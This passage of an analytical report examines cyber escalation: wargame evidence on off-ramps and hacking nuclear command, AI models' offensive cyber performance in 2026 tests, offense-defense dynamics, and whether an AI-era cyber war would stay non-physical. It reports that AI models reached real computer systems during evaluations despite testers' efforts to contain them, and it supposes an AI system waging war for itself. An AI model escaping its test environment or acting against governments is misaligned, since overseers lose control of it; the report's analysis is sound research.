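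Six games are a small sample, however many people play in each. All the players were also on the American side, and the United States usually has stronger conventional forces than its opponents. Schneider suggests that players may have seen no reason to risk a cyberattack when they had sanctions and bombers. In that case, a weaker country might behave differently.

The sixth game shows how an individual leader can drive escalation. The player in charge of the home team followed a strategy of "escalate to dominate", hacking civilian and military targets early and then launching a large conventional offensive. The cyberattacks came before the use of force, but as the first step in an offensive that the player wanted anyway.

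### Testing the off-ramp

Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano, the main advocates of the off-ramp theory, argue that a cyber operation also lets a leader show resolve with little risk. Their favourite real example is the American operation against Iran in June 2019.

Jensen and David Banks described an early wargame in The Monkey Cage, a political science blog, in 2018. Military officers and students played the United States or China in a crisis over the South China Sea. They often tried to calm the crisis and rarely used offensive cyber operations. Those playing China preferred to gather intelligence and wait. In a follow-up survey of 800 people, 52% chose to de-escalate, 30% chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% chose escalatory cyber operations.

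These results suggest that people don't rush into cyber conflict. They are weak evidence that cyber operations serve as an alternative to armed force, because players who don't use their cyber weapons aren't using them in place of missiles.

Jensen and Valeriano's later game was a better test. Each player received one of four briefing packets about a crisis between two invented nuclear powers, Green and Purple. The packets were modelled on papers that the US National Security Council uses, and differed in whether Purple seemed to be using cyber operations and whether Green could use them in reply. About half of the 400 players were students and a quarter were in the military. Each player gave a first reaction and then picked three responses from a list. Jensen and Valeriano had scored every response by how escalatory they thought it was.

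| Briefing packet (100 players each) | First reaction: de-escalate | First reaction: escalate | Final choices more escalatory than average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple uses cyber, Green can too | 41% | 5% | 29% |
| Purple uses cyber, Green can't | 44% | 3% | 48% |
| Purple doesn't, Green can | 57% | 7% | 30% |
| Neither uses cyber | 28% | 5% | 41% |

The last column gives the best experimental evidence for off-ramps. Across all packets, 29.5% of players with cyber options made unusually escalatory choices, compared with 44.5% of players without them, a gap of 15 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 6 to 24). For example, some players chose to steal the personal data of Purple's soldiers, while others chose a public show of force with ships and aircraft.

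The first reactions are harder to interpret. When Purple wasn't using cyber operations, players with cyber options were twice as likely to want to de-escalate as players without them, but they gave this answer before reviewing the list of responses. The 29-point gap is too large to be due to chance, so either they had learned about their cyber options from something earlier in the packet, or the groups differed in some other way.

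Jensen and Valeriano also presented the Green and Purple crisis to 1,000 adults in each of the United States, Russia and Israel, and published the results in the Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* in November 2019. Russians were the most likely to want to escalate, at 16%, compared with 10% of Americans and 5.5% of Israelis. But they were also the most likely to want to de-escalate, at 51%, compared with 39% of Americans and 47% of Israelis.

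The cyber details made almost no difference. Adding the three countries together gives these shares:

| Version of the crisis | De-escalate | Respond in proportion | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cyber incident started it | 45.6% | 43.9% | 10.5% |
| Something else started it | 45.9% | 43.9% | 10.3% |
| Cyber responses available | 46.0% | 43.5% | 10.4% |
| No cyber responses available | 45.4% | 44.3% | 10.3% |

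Jensen and Valeriano report that Russians de-escalated more often when they had cyber options, at 53% compared with 49% without them. A gap of that size between groups of 500 could easily be chance. So the survey is good evidence that a cyber trigger doesn't make the public more aggressive, but weak evidence that cyber options make people calmer.

The specific responses people chose fit the off-ramp theory better. Among Americans who wanted a proportional response, 42% of those without cyber options chose a show of military force, compared with 27% of those with them. However, people with cyber options had a longer list to choose from, and they were also less likely to choose quiet diplomatic warnings (59%, compared with 68%). Cyber options seem to have displaced some diplomacy as well as some military threats.

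Of the 77 Russians who wanted to escalate and had cyber options, 24 chose to attack the rival's nuclear command and control.

### Hacking a rival's nuclear command

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) focused on that option in a much larger game, described in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*. They divided 580 players into 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country. In the first scenario, an equally strong neighbour stirs up a revolt in a border region and declares the region its own. In the second, the neighbour invades and considers using nuclear weapons first.

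Some teams had an "exploit", a way to hack the neighbour's nuclear command and stop the neighbour from launching. Some had a "vulnerability", meaning that the neighbour could do the same to them. Others had both or neither. The researchers described both hacks in nearly identical words, as likely to work, though for an unknown length of time.

If the fear of losing nuclear weapons pushes countries to strike first, the teams with only a vulnerability should have been the most dangerous. They were among the most restrained:

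| Team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Hacked nuclear command, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | No exploit provided | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | No exploit provided | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and only 9% did in the second, which is about ten teams at most. With so few teams, the difference between 21% and 11% means little. Every team that used nuclear weapons had an exploit, which is more informative.

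The written plans support this. For the second scenario, 43 teams planned to disable or destroy the neighbour's nuclear forces. Twenty relied on hacking alone, 19 combined it with other attacks such as air strikes, and only four did not use hacking. The exploit made a disarming attack look possible, and many teams then planned the other attacks needed to complete it.

Schneider and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. Part of the teams' confidence came from the researchers, who had told them that the exploit would probably work. Two other results are better evidence of overconfidence. A little over 30% of the teams without an exploit still wrote one into their plans for the second scenario, and teams generally worried less about the vulnerability than the identical wording justified.

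Vulnerability mostly made players cautious. Among players whose teams had only a vulnerability, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said it made them more restrained with nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their own weapons would work, which gave them less reason to threaten anyone. This is some evidence against the fear that a country would launch its weapons before it lost them.

Vulnerability was dangerous in another way, though, because some teams protected their ability to retaliate by letting junior commanders launch nuclear weapons or by automating the launch. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its nuclear command.

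Many players said they hacked the neighbour's nuclear command because it was a "less escalatory option", which they thought was covert and perhaps deniable. The game had no live opponents, but if one of their teams had faced the team with those orders, its cautious choice could have started a nuclear war. This is the clearest example in any of these games of how inadvertent escalation could happen.

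Only 27% of the players had government experience, though 56% were senior professionals of some kind. Groups also restrained their leaders in ways that a real government might not. One head of state who pushed for nuclear weapons reported being "overruled and impeached", which is harder to do in a real crisis.

### Whether leaders should rely on off-ramps

Fischerkeller (2022), in *What Do We Know About Cyber Operations During Militarized Crises?*, argues that no government should count on cyber operations to provide a way out of a crisis between nuclear-armed equals, because nobody has experience of using them that way in such a crisis. Much of the research is also based on ordinary rivalry. Fischerkeller reviewed the disputes in the dyadic dataset and found none that scholars would call a crisis.

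He also thinks that Jensen and Valeriano's survey couldn't support their conclusion. Respondents first said whether they wanted to de-escalate. Those who did then chose from a list of responses that the researchers had already labelled as de-escalatory. Their choices don't show that these responses would reduce tension, and Jensen and Valeriano accept that the opponent might see them as aggressive.

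A crisis also makes mistakes more dangerous, because victims are less willing to believe that damage was accidental. For example, an attack on a small local power grid might spread to a much larger one. The two sides also have few shared rules about which cyber operations are acceptable during a crisis.

Fischerkeller disputes the suggestion in American military doctrine that operations the attacker can undo, such as a temporary shutdown, may carry less risk. He draws on Thomas Schelling's idea that the advantage in a crisis often goes to the side that leaves its opponent the "last clear chance" to avoid disaster. A state that uses a reversible operation keeps that chance for itself, because it can still undo the operation. Its opponent may take this as weakness and push harder. He thinks this would be especially likely in a crisis over Taiwan, because Chinese leaders believe the United States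 is in decline.

This last argument is about winning a crisis, which isn't the same as avoiding a war. If both sides follow Schelling's advice, each leaves the other the last chance to avoid war, and neither may take it. A government that cares most about avoiding war might reasonably accept looking a little weak.

The best reply to Fischerkeller's wider objection is how targets behave. He cites the Naval War College games as evidence that players find cyber operations escalatory, and quotes a player who said "this is cyber—it's different psychologically." He presents the remark as a reason for not launching cyberattacks, but in Schneider's account it helps to explain why players didn't respond to them. Targets in those games faced serious cyberattacks during a crisis and held back every time. In the three-country survey, a cyber trigger made people no more likely to escalate.

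For a leader who feels forced to act, the alternative to a cyber operation may also be an air strike, which can go wrong too and is much more likely to kill people. Doing nothing is rarely the alternative, so a cyber operation can be the better choice even if it is dangerous.

I think this reply works for limited operations that stay well away from nuclear forces. Such an operation is probably less provocative than bombing the same country. But proponents of the off-ramp theory often also claim that the operation will help end the crisis, and Fischerkeller is right that no game has shown this. The targets in the Naval War College games were also American officials, so we can still largely only guess how Chinese or Russian officials would respond.

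### Dangerous to use but easy to ignore

It seems odd that the same officials feared a cyberattack would start a nuclear war but ignored the cyberattacks they suffered. If they had assumed their enemies would react to cyberattacks as they themselves did, they would have had much less to fear.

General caution explains only some of this. A cautious team avoids both provoking the other side and retaliating, but these players launched conventional strikes and put nuclear forces on alert, so something about cyber operations in particular must also have held them back.

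Schneider suggests that players thinking about launching a cyberattack may be carrying over fears about nuclear weapons. The US military long placed its cyber forces under Strategic Command, which also controls nuclear weapons, and officials often called cyber weapons "strategic". In The Record's interview *Wargames director Jackie Schneider*, she says that players who suffer a cyberattack, by contrast, have to work out what failed and whether it was deliberate. This gives them "emotional distance" from the attack and makes them less inclined to respond violently. The cyber specialists in her games used their tools with more subtlety but otherwise handled crises much like everyone else.

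The 2023 game shows that the fear of using cyber weapons can change with the situation. When teams faced an equal opponent and had a tool likely to work, most used it in the second scenario, even against nuclear command. This fits Schneider's suggestion that players in the earlier games held back partly because the United States had better options. The 2023 players were also a more mixed group, so the two sets of games aren't directly comparable.

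*Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) uses a game called Tantalus to test how attackers respond to threats. It reports on 394 games with 1,090 players. In each round, players secretly choose an action, receive any threats from the others, and can then change their choice before the action takes place. Researchers can therefore see when a threat stops an attack, which they can almost never see in real life.

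Players planning a cyberattack were just as likely to back down as players planning a conventional attack, yet players made far fewer threats to prevent cyberattacks than to prevent conventional ones. Similarly, in the Naval War College games, attackers took the risk of retaliation seriously, but victims showed little interest in retaliating. Threats to retaliate *by* hacking were less effective than nuclear threats.

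Anyone could play Tantalus online (Sandia Lab News, *Researchers develop tantalizing method to study cyberdeterrence*, 2024), so the results may not apply to officials.

If attackers hold back because they overestimate how strongly victims will respond, they could become less restrained as they learn that responses are milder than they expected. They could then go too far, because a victim that ignored earlier cyberattacks may still respond to one on its nuclear command.

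The victims' restraint may depend on having time to think. Breaking Defense describes a US Army exercise set in 2027, in which an enemy uses AI to launch repeated cyberattacks that adapt to the Army's defences, arguably too fast for a human defender to keep up with. Executives from 14 technology companies took part, along with US Cyber Command. Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's chief cyber adviser, asked whether the degree of human involvement should change during a conflict. In another exercise, CSIS's *Red Kraken*, members of Congress played the US government in a crisis over Taiwan, and an AI agent played the Chinese government.

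Officials can use exercises like these to find where their plans fail, but without a comparison group they can't tell whether faster attacks make people more aggressive. A useful experiment would give some teams an hour to respond to a cyberattack and others five minutes. It should also let teams hand the response to software, since some teams in the 2023 game were willing to automate even a nuclear launch.

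## Whether more capable AI would remove the technical limits on cyberattack

The argument that cyber conflict stays limited because its tools are weak dates from 2019, when skilled people did nearly all the work of hacking. By December 2026 AI systems could do much of that work, and they have sharply cut the time and money needed to break into networks. There is much less evidence that they can cause severe and lasting damage to chosen targets, and the 2019 argument depends mainly on how hard it is to cause such damage.

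### The Zero Energy test

The best public evidence comes from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how three OpenAI models attacked a cyber range, a simulated network built for practising attacks. The range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike the institute's earlier ranges, it had no weak route deliberately left for the models to find, and the models had to work without human help.

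| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The times and costs are from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several ways the conditions favoured the models. The institute switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit help with hacking. The network had automatic defences but no security staff watching it. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended. They had no passwords, but they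 began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold. The test therefore shows that they could take over a well-designed network from a foothold, but not that they could have got in from outside.

Even so, progress was fast. In April 2026 the institute had reported the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network with a planted attack route. Zero Energy took five months to build and secure and had passed an expert design review, but a model defeated it the first time the institute used it. The institute describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", since passing one test doesn't show the most a model can do.

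### Preparation time

The Russian operations that Maschmeyer studied took three to 31 months, while a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took less than a day. Criminals and governments are also getting faster with ARTEX, a free hacking platform released in July 2026 that runs on commercial AI models. The FBI has warned that some ARTEX intrusions went from first targeting to administrator-level access in under three hours (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*).

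A government that enters a crisis without access to a rival's networks may therefore no longer need a year to gain it. This weakens the first step of Borghard and Lonergan's argument, which is that leaders often lack a suitable operation when they want one.

But the Russian hackers had a harder job. They had to learn how particular substations worked and how to switch them off before they could black out part of Ukraine, whereas Zero Energy had no machinery to study. Some military networks also have no connection to the internet, and working faster doesn't help a hacker who can't reach them.

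Some of the delay came from US Cyber Command's patient habits and from waiting for a president's approval, not from technical limits. AI won't shorten delays of this kind unless governments let it act with less supervision.

### Reliability

Twelve successes in twelve runs is an impressive record, but it allows for some failures. By the same 95% standard as for the incident datasets, the true success rate could be as low as

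0.05^(1/12) ≈ 78%.

All twelve runs were also against the same network. A military planner needs to know how often a model would succeed against networks it hasn't seen, and tests on varied targets give much lower figures. Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, or 38%. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 34, or 15%. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in another test the model scored 100% on an older set of software flaws but only 39% on flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model may have seen the older ones in training, but in either case the lower score is the better guide to how it would perform against a new target.

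Whether a 38% success rate is good enough depends on what the attacker wants. If each attempt is independent, an attacker that tries ten targets and needs only one will succeed about 99% of the time, but an attacker that needs five particular targets will get all five less than 1% of the time, because 0.38^5 is about 0.008. AI at this level is therefore much more useful to thieves and extortionists than to an officer who must shut down specific air defence radars before the aircraft arrive.

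Real defenders would lower these rates further. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends adding active defenders to tests, because models may soon solve every test without them.

### Control over where an attack goes

AI has helped least with control, and there is some evidence that it has made control harder. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. Most got in by basic means, such as using exposed passwords or keys. The testers were among the world's leading experts on these models, yet they failed to keep them inside the test. An army that made the same mistake during a crisis could escalate it by accident.

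An AI attacker could in principle be more selective than older malware. NotPetya spread automatically and could not distinguish a Danish shipping company's computers from a Ukrainian ministry's. An AI agent can read the documents on a machine, work out who owns it, and stop if the owner is not a target. That might allow an attack to be both broad and selective, which Maschmeyer's trade-off makes very difficult. Zero Energy couldn't test this because the range had no connection to outside systems.

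For now, attackers keep control of their AI by supervising it. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that people still choose the targets and oversee the AI in the attacks the FBI describes. An attacker who checks every step loses much of the speed AI provides, and one who doesn't has to trust the AI's judgement. Attackers therefore still trade speed against control, although the delay now comes from checking the work instead of doing it.

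### Breaking in and breaking things

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they exploited old weaknesses, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks the agency had seen (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) warned of campaigns against critical infrastructure, governments and police forces around the world since at least October. An executive order requires the FBI to call AI "super intelligence".

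The harm that officials and journalists have described was mostly lost data and interrupted services:

- An attack that the European Commission detected on 22 October reportedly disrupted its payroll, leave, medical reimbursement and translation systems for more than ten days. The Commission had itself taken several services offline as a precaution. Investigators later found that the attack had exposed the names and email addresses of people using the EU Academy website, according to Kovacs (2026), in *European Commission Uncovers Data Breach in Cyberattack Investigation*.
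- In Japan, attackers obtained about 260 million personal records in roughly half a year. That is more than twice the population, so the total counts many people more than once. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that many of the attacks used AI tools, which means that some did not.
- The US cybersecurity agency CISA responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, as Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, reports. The FBI named neither victims nor culprits.

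These attacks count as espionage and disruption in the incident datasets. None of the reported attacks comes near level seven on Valeriano and Maness's scale, where sustained damage to a whole country begins. Victims may have kept worse harm secret, but a government would struggle to hide a long blackout or many deaths.

To cause lasting physical harm, an attacker needs more than access. The attacker has to know what the machinery does and which commands would damage it, get past the safety devices, and stop operators from repairing or bypassing the equipment. Stuxnet's makers spent months or years spying on one type of plant. After the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, operators restored power within six hours.

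AI has made some progress here too. Earlier in 2026, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete Cooling Tower, the AI Security Institute's simulation of an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Models have improved a good deal since then, so the success rate is probably higher now. But taking over a simulated controller is different from wrecking a real turbine. An attacker can't practise on its enemy's turbine, so it may not find out that its plan is wrong until the plan fails.

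Poorly protected equipment is the exception. Hackers started fires in French shops by changing refrigerator settings, which suggests that AI could increase physical damage through many small targets sooner than through a few large ones. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, attacking a thousand networks like Zero Energy would take about $168,000. In Maschmeyer's terms, AI is raising the intensity of attacks by adding targets before it increases the damage to each one.

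The NCSC forecasts AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure in Britain within two years, according to the headline of its *Cyber chief* (2026). RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the agency also thinks attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology on a large scale by 2028. Power stations and waterworks often run old technology because replacing it means stopping the plant.

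The difference between gaining access and causing damage matters for the risk of war. By December 2026, AI had mostly weakened Borghard and Lonergan's reasons for thinking that hacking back is unsatisfying, but not their reason for thinking that military retaliation is unnecessary. If their argument is right, rivals should hack each other more in the near term, but not yet bomb each other more. That forecast would change once an attacker could cut power to a rival's cities for weeks.

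### Capabilities that attackers lose by using them

The attacks of autumn 2026 mostly avoided exposing secret capabilities, because they used public tools against known weaknesses. A state can use the same free platform as thousands of criminals without revealing a secret capability.

Such a tool is also hard to withdraw. The code-sharing site GitHub removed ARTEX on 8 October, but ThreatRoundup cites a count that found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet by late November. About 90% of them first appeared after the removal. Some belong to researchers and security testers rather than attackers.

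AI helps attackers find replacements for the secret flaws they use, but it also helps defenders repair flaws sooner. The number of usable flaws a state holds is roughly the rate at which it finds them multiplied by how long each one lasts. A state that finds ten a month, each lasting a year, has about 120. If AI raises its discoveries to a hundred a month but each flaw lasts only five weeks, it still has about 120. The state now loses little by using one, because it will find another within hours. But a war plan that depends on one particular flaw would be out of date in five weeks.

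If cyber weapons are easy to replace, states should be less tempted to use them in a crisis before the enemy repairs the flaws they exploit. The temptation would remain for access that is hard to regain, such as a hidden foothold in an isolated military network, and those are the footholds that matter most at the start of a war.

### Working out who did it

Difficulty of attribution limits the victim more than the attacker, and so far AI seems to have increased it.

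Investigators often recognise a hacking group by its favourite tools and working habits. Those habits would be less useful for identifying the attacker if criminals and several governments all used ARTEX and the AI chose most of the steps. The FBI's notice lists traces that can show ARTEX was used, but not who used it. Investigators could also find two intruders' traces mixed together. In RAND's tests, one AI model saved time and money by building on progress that a different model had already made in the same system.

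Unskilled people can also do more than they used to, so there are more suspects. The Solar Sunrise intruders of 1998 turned out to be teenagers with an older mentor, not Iraqi agents. Today's teenagers could get further, and an official in a crisis would find it harder to rule them out.

It is easy to overstate how much AI helps attackers hide. The NCSC says that current AI attacks are noisy and therefore easy to detect, although it warns that future tools may be stealthier. Governments also identify attackers through spies and intercepted messages, which can still reveal an attacker who uses the same hacking tool as others. The Commission had not named its attacker four weeks after detecting the attack, but France took about that long to name Iran, so the delay may have had little to do with AI.

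Making attacks harder to attribute wouldn't reliably prevent retaliation either, because people in the survey by Jardine, Porter and Shandler fell back on their existing views of the suspected country.

### Whether defenders gain as much

Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws. In November 2026 the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the project behind Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the exploitation of flaws. Three weeks later the agency announced the rise in AI-assisted attacks. The two statements are compatible, since attackers may have switched to AI tools without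 exploiting more flaws in total, but exploitation may also have started to rise by then.

Over two weeks, staff at the AI Security Institute used several AI models to search a test copy of its research platform for mistakes in the settings. They found and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. This is good evidence that AI helps a skilled security team with time to spare, but most organisations don't have such a team.

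AI can also make some flaws impossible through formal verification, in which a program checks every step of a mathematical proof that software has a stated property. Writing such proofs used to be extremely slow. The proof for seL4, a small operating system core, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs. These proofs cover only the properties someone thought to state. A proof that a program can't crash with a memory error doesn't protect against a stolen password, and exposed keys and careless settings led to many of the break-ins of 2026.

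The standard analysis of this contest is *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, a 2019 article by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe. In their simple models, growing investment by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later.

A small example of this kind shows why. Suppose that a system has 100 flaws. The attacker finds each one with probability s, and the defender independently finds and repairs each one with the same probability. The attacker can use only the flaws that it has found and the defender has missed, which on average is

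100 × s × (1 − s).

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Average number the attacker can use | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | Over 99% |
| 50% | 25 | Over 99% |
| 90% | 9 | Over 99% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

As both sides improve, the average rises until each side finds half the flaws, and then falls. The last column is less encouraging for defenders, because an attacker that needs only one flaw is in a strong position until the defender has repaired almost all of them. Real attacks usually require several flaws in a row, which helps the defender, but software companies add new flaws with every update.

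The example assumes that the two sides search independently. If both use the same AI model, they will tend to find the same flaws, and a defender who searches first could fix most of the flaws the attacker would have found. That is a strong argument for giving defenders early access to new models. OpenAI offers a version of GPT-6.2 with fewer restrictions to approved security users, according to Thesis9. Early access helps only until attackers have an equally good model, and it doesn't help against an attacker with a better private model.

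Several people who study the problem expect attackers to do better than defenders for now. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that attackers can use AI more freely. An attacker usually loses little if its AI breaks something, but a hospital whose AI shuts down the wrong server may have to cancel surgeries, so it wants a person to approve each change. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, points to rising computing costs. Older automated tools were cheap enough to run everywhere, but if the best AI is expensive, defenders may not be able to afford it for all their systems, while attackers can concentrate on a few targets.

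Zero Energy's prices make this cost argument look weaker than it did in 2025. A company that can pay for a security review can easily pay $168 for an AI to attack a copy of its network. Repairs cost more, because somebody has to test and install them and sometimes replace old machines.

Attackers and defenders have been more evenly matched in direct contests between AI agents. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes matches in which agents attacked and defended at the same time, and offers the results as evidence against a built-in advantage for attackers. The results depended on what counted as successful defence. Repairing a flaw is easier than repairing it without interrupting the service, and keeping every intruder out as well is harder still. A real bank has to do all of this. The matches also predate the models of 2026, so they don't show who would win now.

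In November the NCSC said that good practice would stop nearly all the attacks it had seen, but the Zero Energy result in December showed the Astra models taking over a network that followed many good practices. Most criminals were probably using cheaper or more restricted AI than Astra. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that on 1 December the agency called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and urged organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet. Good practice still works against today's ordinary attacker, but it may not be enough when models like Astra become widely available without safeguards.

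Faster attacks will also push defenders to automate. The FBI recommends that organisations let software cancel stolen credentials and isolate infected machines immediately, and have people review the decision afterwards. This is much safer than letting software retaliate, and it could give leaders back some of the time they lose in a fast attack.

### Measurements that would show the limits had gone

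The best-known capability threshold doesn't settle whether more capable AI would remove the technical limits on cyberattack. OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability as "Critical" if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the threshold, and the AI Security Institute's results support that. But a model could qualify even if its attack did no damage, spread beyond its target or was traced to whoever launched it.

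A separate measurement for each limit would be more useful:

| Limit | Result that would show it had gone |
|---|---|
| Preparation time | A model goes from no access to a working attack on unfamiliar, specialised equipment within days |
| Reliability | It succeeds nearly every time on many different networks with active defenders, and predicts the effects correctly |
| Control | It leaves neighbouring systems alone, including ones that look like the target |
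| Damage | It puts realistic test equipment out of action for weeks, despite operators' efforts to restore it |
| Loss after use | It regains access within days after defenders discover it and repair the flaws |
| Attribution | Investigators in blind exercises usually can't identify the attacker, even after months |

Showing that a model is reliable would take the most testing. For testers to conclude with 95% confidence that a model succeeds against at least 95% of networks of some kind, it would have to succeed against 59 different networks of that kind in a row. Each network takes five months of work to build, so the AI Security Institute couldn't build that many by hand, though AI might help.

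The damage test matters most for the risk of war, but it is the hardest to run in public because the results would help attackers. Governments could run it on real industrial equipment in closed laboratories and publish only whether the damage lasted. They could also watch the incident datasets for attacks at level seven or above that took only days to prepare. If such attacks began to appear, the limits would no longer hold in practice, whatever the tests had found. Counts of AI-assisted intrusions can't show this, because even a hundredfold increase could consist entirely of data theft.

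## Whether a cyber-only war between AI powers would stay out of the physical world

In a cyber-only war, both sides would try to win through computer networks without using physical force. No two states have fought one. States have hacked each other for decades, but a state that wanted a decisive result, as Russia did in Ukraine in 2022, also sent troops. The incident datasets are therefore weak evidence about such a war, and any forecast depends mostly on reasoning about what each side could gain and lose.

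Suppose two AI powers, A and B, can each take over a well-defended network within a day and keep it out of action for weeks. The tests of late 2026 come close to showing the first ability but not the second. A tries to make B give in by shutting down B's military communications, power grid and banks, and B does the same to A. Both hold back their missiles at first, but either might fire them if it starts to lose.

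The combatants could be two governments whose leaders still decide when to use force, or two governments that have handed some of those decisions to software. One combatant could also be an AI system fighting for itself, with no territory or citizens.

### Reasons to keep the fighting inside networks

A physical war would probably do both sides more damage than the cyber war they were already in. Engineers can often restore a hacked computer from a backup, but a bombed chip factory takes years to replace. A and B would also rely on many of the same undersea cables, cloud companies and payment systems, so either would hurt itself by destroying them.

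Nuclear weapons further discourage physical attacks. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* considers whether China would attack American AI projects to stop the United States from building artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that outperforms people in every strategically important field. One reason to doubt it is that China would fear retaliation, and nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars. Another is that missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects would be far outside accepted behaviour, whereas governments have got used to cyberattacks.

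Attribution should also be easier than in peacetime. AI has so far made it harder to tell who carried out a single intrusion, but two states in an open cyber war already know their main enemy. This makes them less likely to bomb a country that hasn't attacked them. It may also make them more willing to retaliate with bombs, since people in Hedgecock and Sukin's 2023 experiment wanted more retaliation when they were sure who the attacker was.

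Delaney adds that a state that can sabotage a rival through the rival's networks has less need to bomb it. This is a good argument about the winning side, but it doesn't apply to the losing side, whose hacking has already failed to achieve enough.

### Reasons to reach for missiles

States have tolerated cyberattacks partly because they lost little by doing so, but losing to an AI power could be much worse. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large lead in AI could let one nuclear power disarm another without suffering devastating retaliation, which no country has been able to do for decades. Delaney thinks even a superintelligence would struggle to do this, because governments can keep nuclear command systems off outside networks, and an ingenious attack might still leave the victim with dozens of working warheads. But a state that expects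 to lose its deterrent soon could still be dangerous, because it has a reason to act while it can.

Leaders would also have less time to think if AI could take over their networks in hours. A government could save time by letting software choose some replies, but then a reply might start before anyone reviewed it. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* argues that the balance of AI capabilities probably would not change how risky escalation looks to leaders. It also warns against blinding a rival completely, because this could trigger an automatic response like that of the Soviet "dead hand", a system for launching nuclear weapons.

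Missiles are also an obvious response to an enemy that hacks with AI, because the AI runs on computers that can be destroyed. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that the data centres used to develop advanced AI are so large and give off so much heat that companies can't easily put them underground. B might spend weeks failing to get A's AI out of its networks, then stop the attack in an afternoon by bombing the computers it runs on or the power lines that supply them. Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centres in March 2026. Bombing would work less well if A had spread the AI across many small sites, which it could do because running an AI takes far fewer computers than developing one.

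A government fighting an AI system that acted for itself would have even more reason to use physical means. The AI could cut off the country's water and electricity, but it would have no population for the government to threaten in return. It would depend on computers and their power supply, which police and electricians could switch off if they were on the government's own soil. If they were abroad, the government would have to persuade another country to act or strike there itself, which could start a war between states.

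### When the losing side would turn to force

A simple illustration with invented numbers shows how these reasons fit together. Let *p* be the amount by which using force would raise the losing side's chance of avoiding defeat, *L* the loss it would avert, and *C* the added cost of a physical war. Force looks worthwhile to the losing side when

*p* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose that *C* is 100 and that force would raise the chance of avoiding defeat by 30 percentage points.

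| What the losing side stands to lose | *L* | *p* × *L* | Is force worthwhile? | *p* needed to justify force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some files and a few days' service | 20 | 6 | No | Even certain success isn't enough |
| A trade dispute | 200 | 60 | No | More than 50% |
| Control of a region | 1,000 | 300 | Yes | More than 10% |
| Its independence | 5,000 | 1,500 | Yes | More than 2% |

The first row resembles most of the incidents in the datasets. B would lose five times as much by launching a missile strike as the strike would save, even if it were certain to work. Low stakes could therefore explain much of the restraint of past decades without any firebreak, but they would give no protection in the last two rows, where the stakes are higher. The more A's hacking threatens to take from B, the smaller the chance of success B needs before force looks worthwhile, so decisive cyberattacks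 make the war harder to contain.

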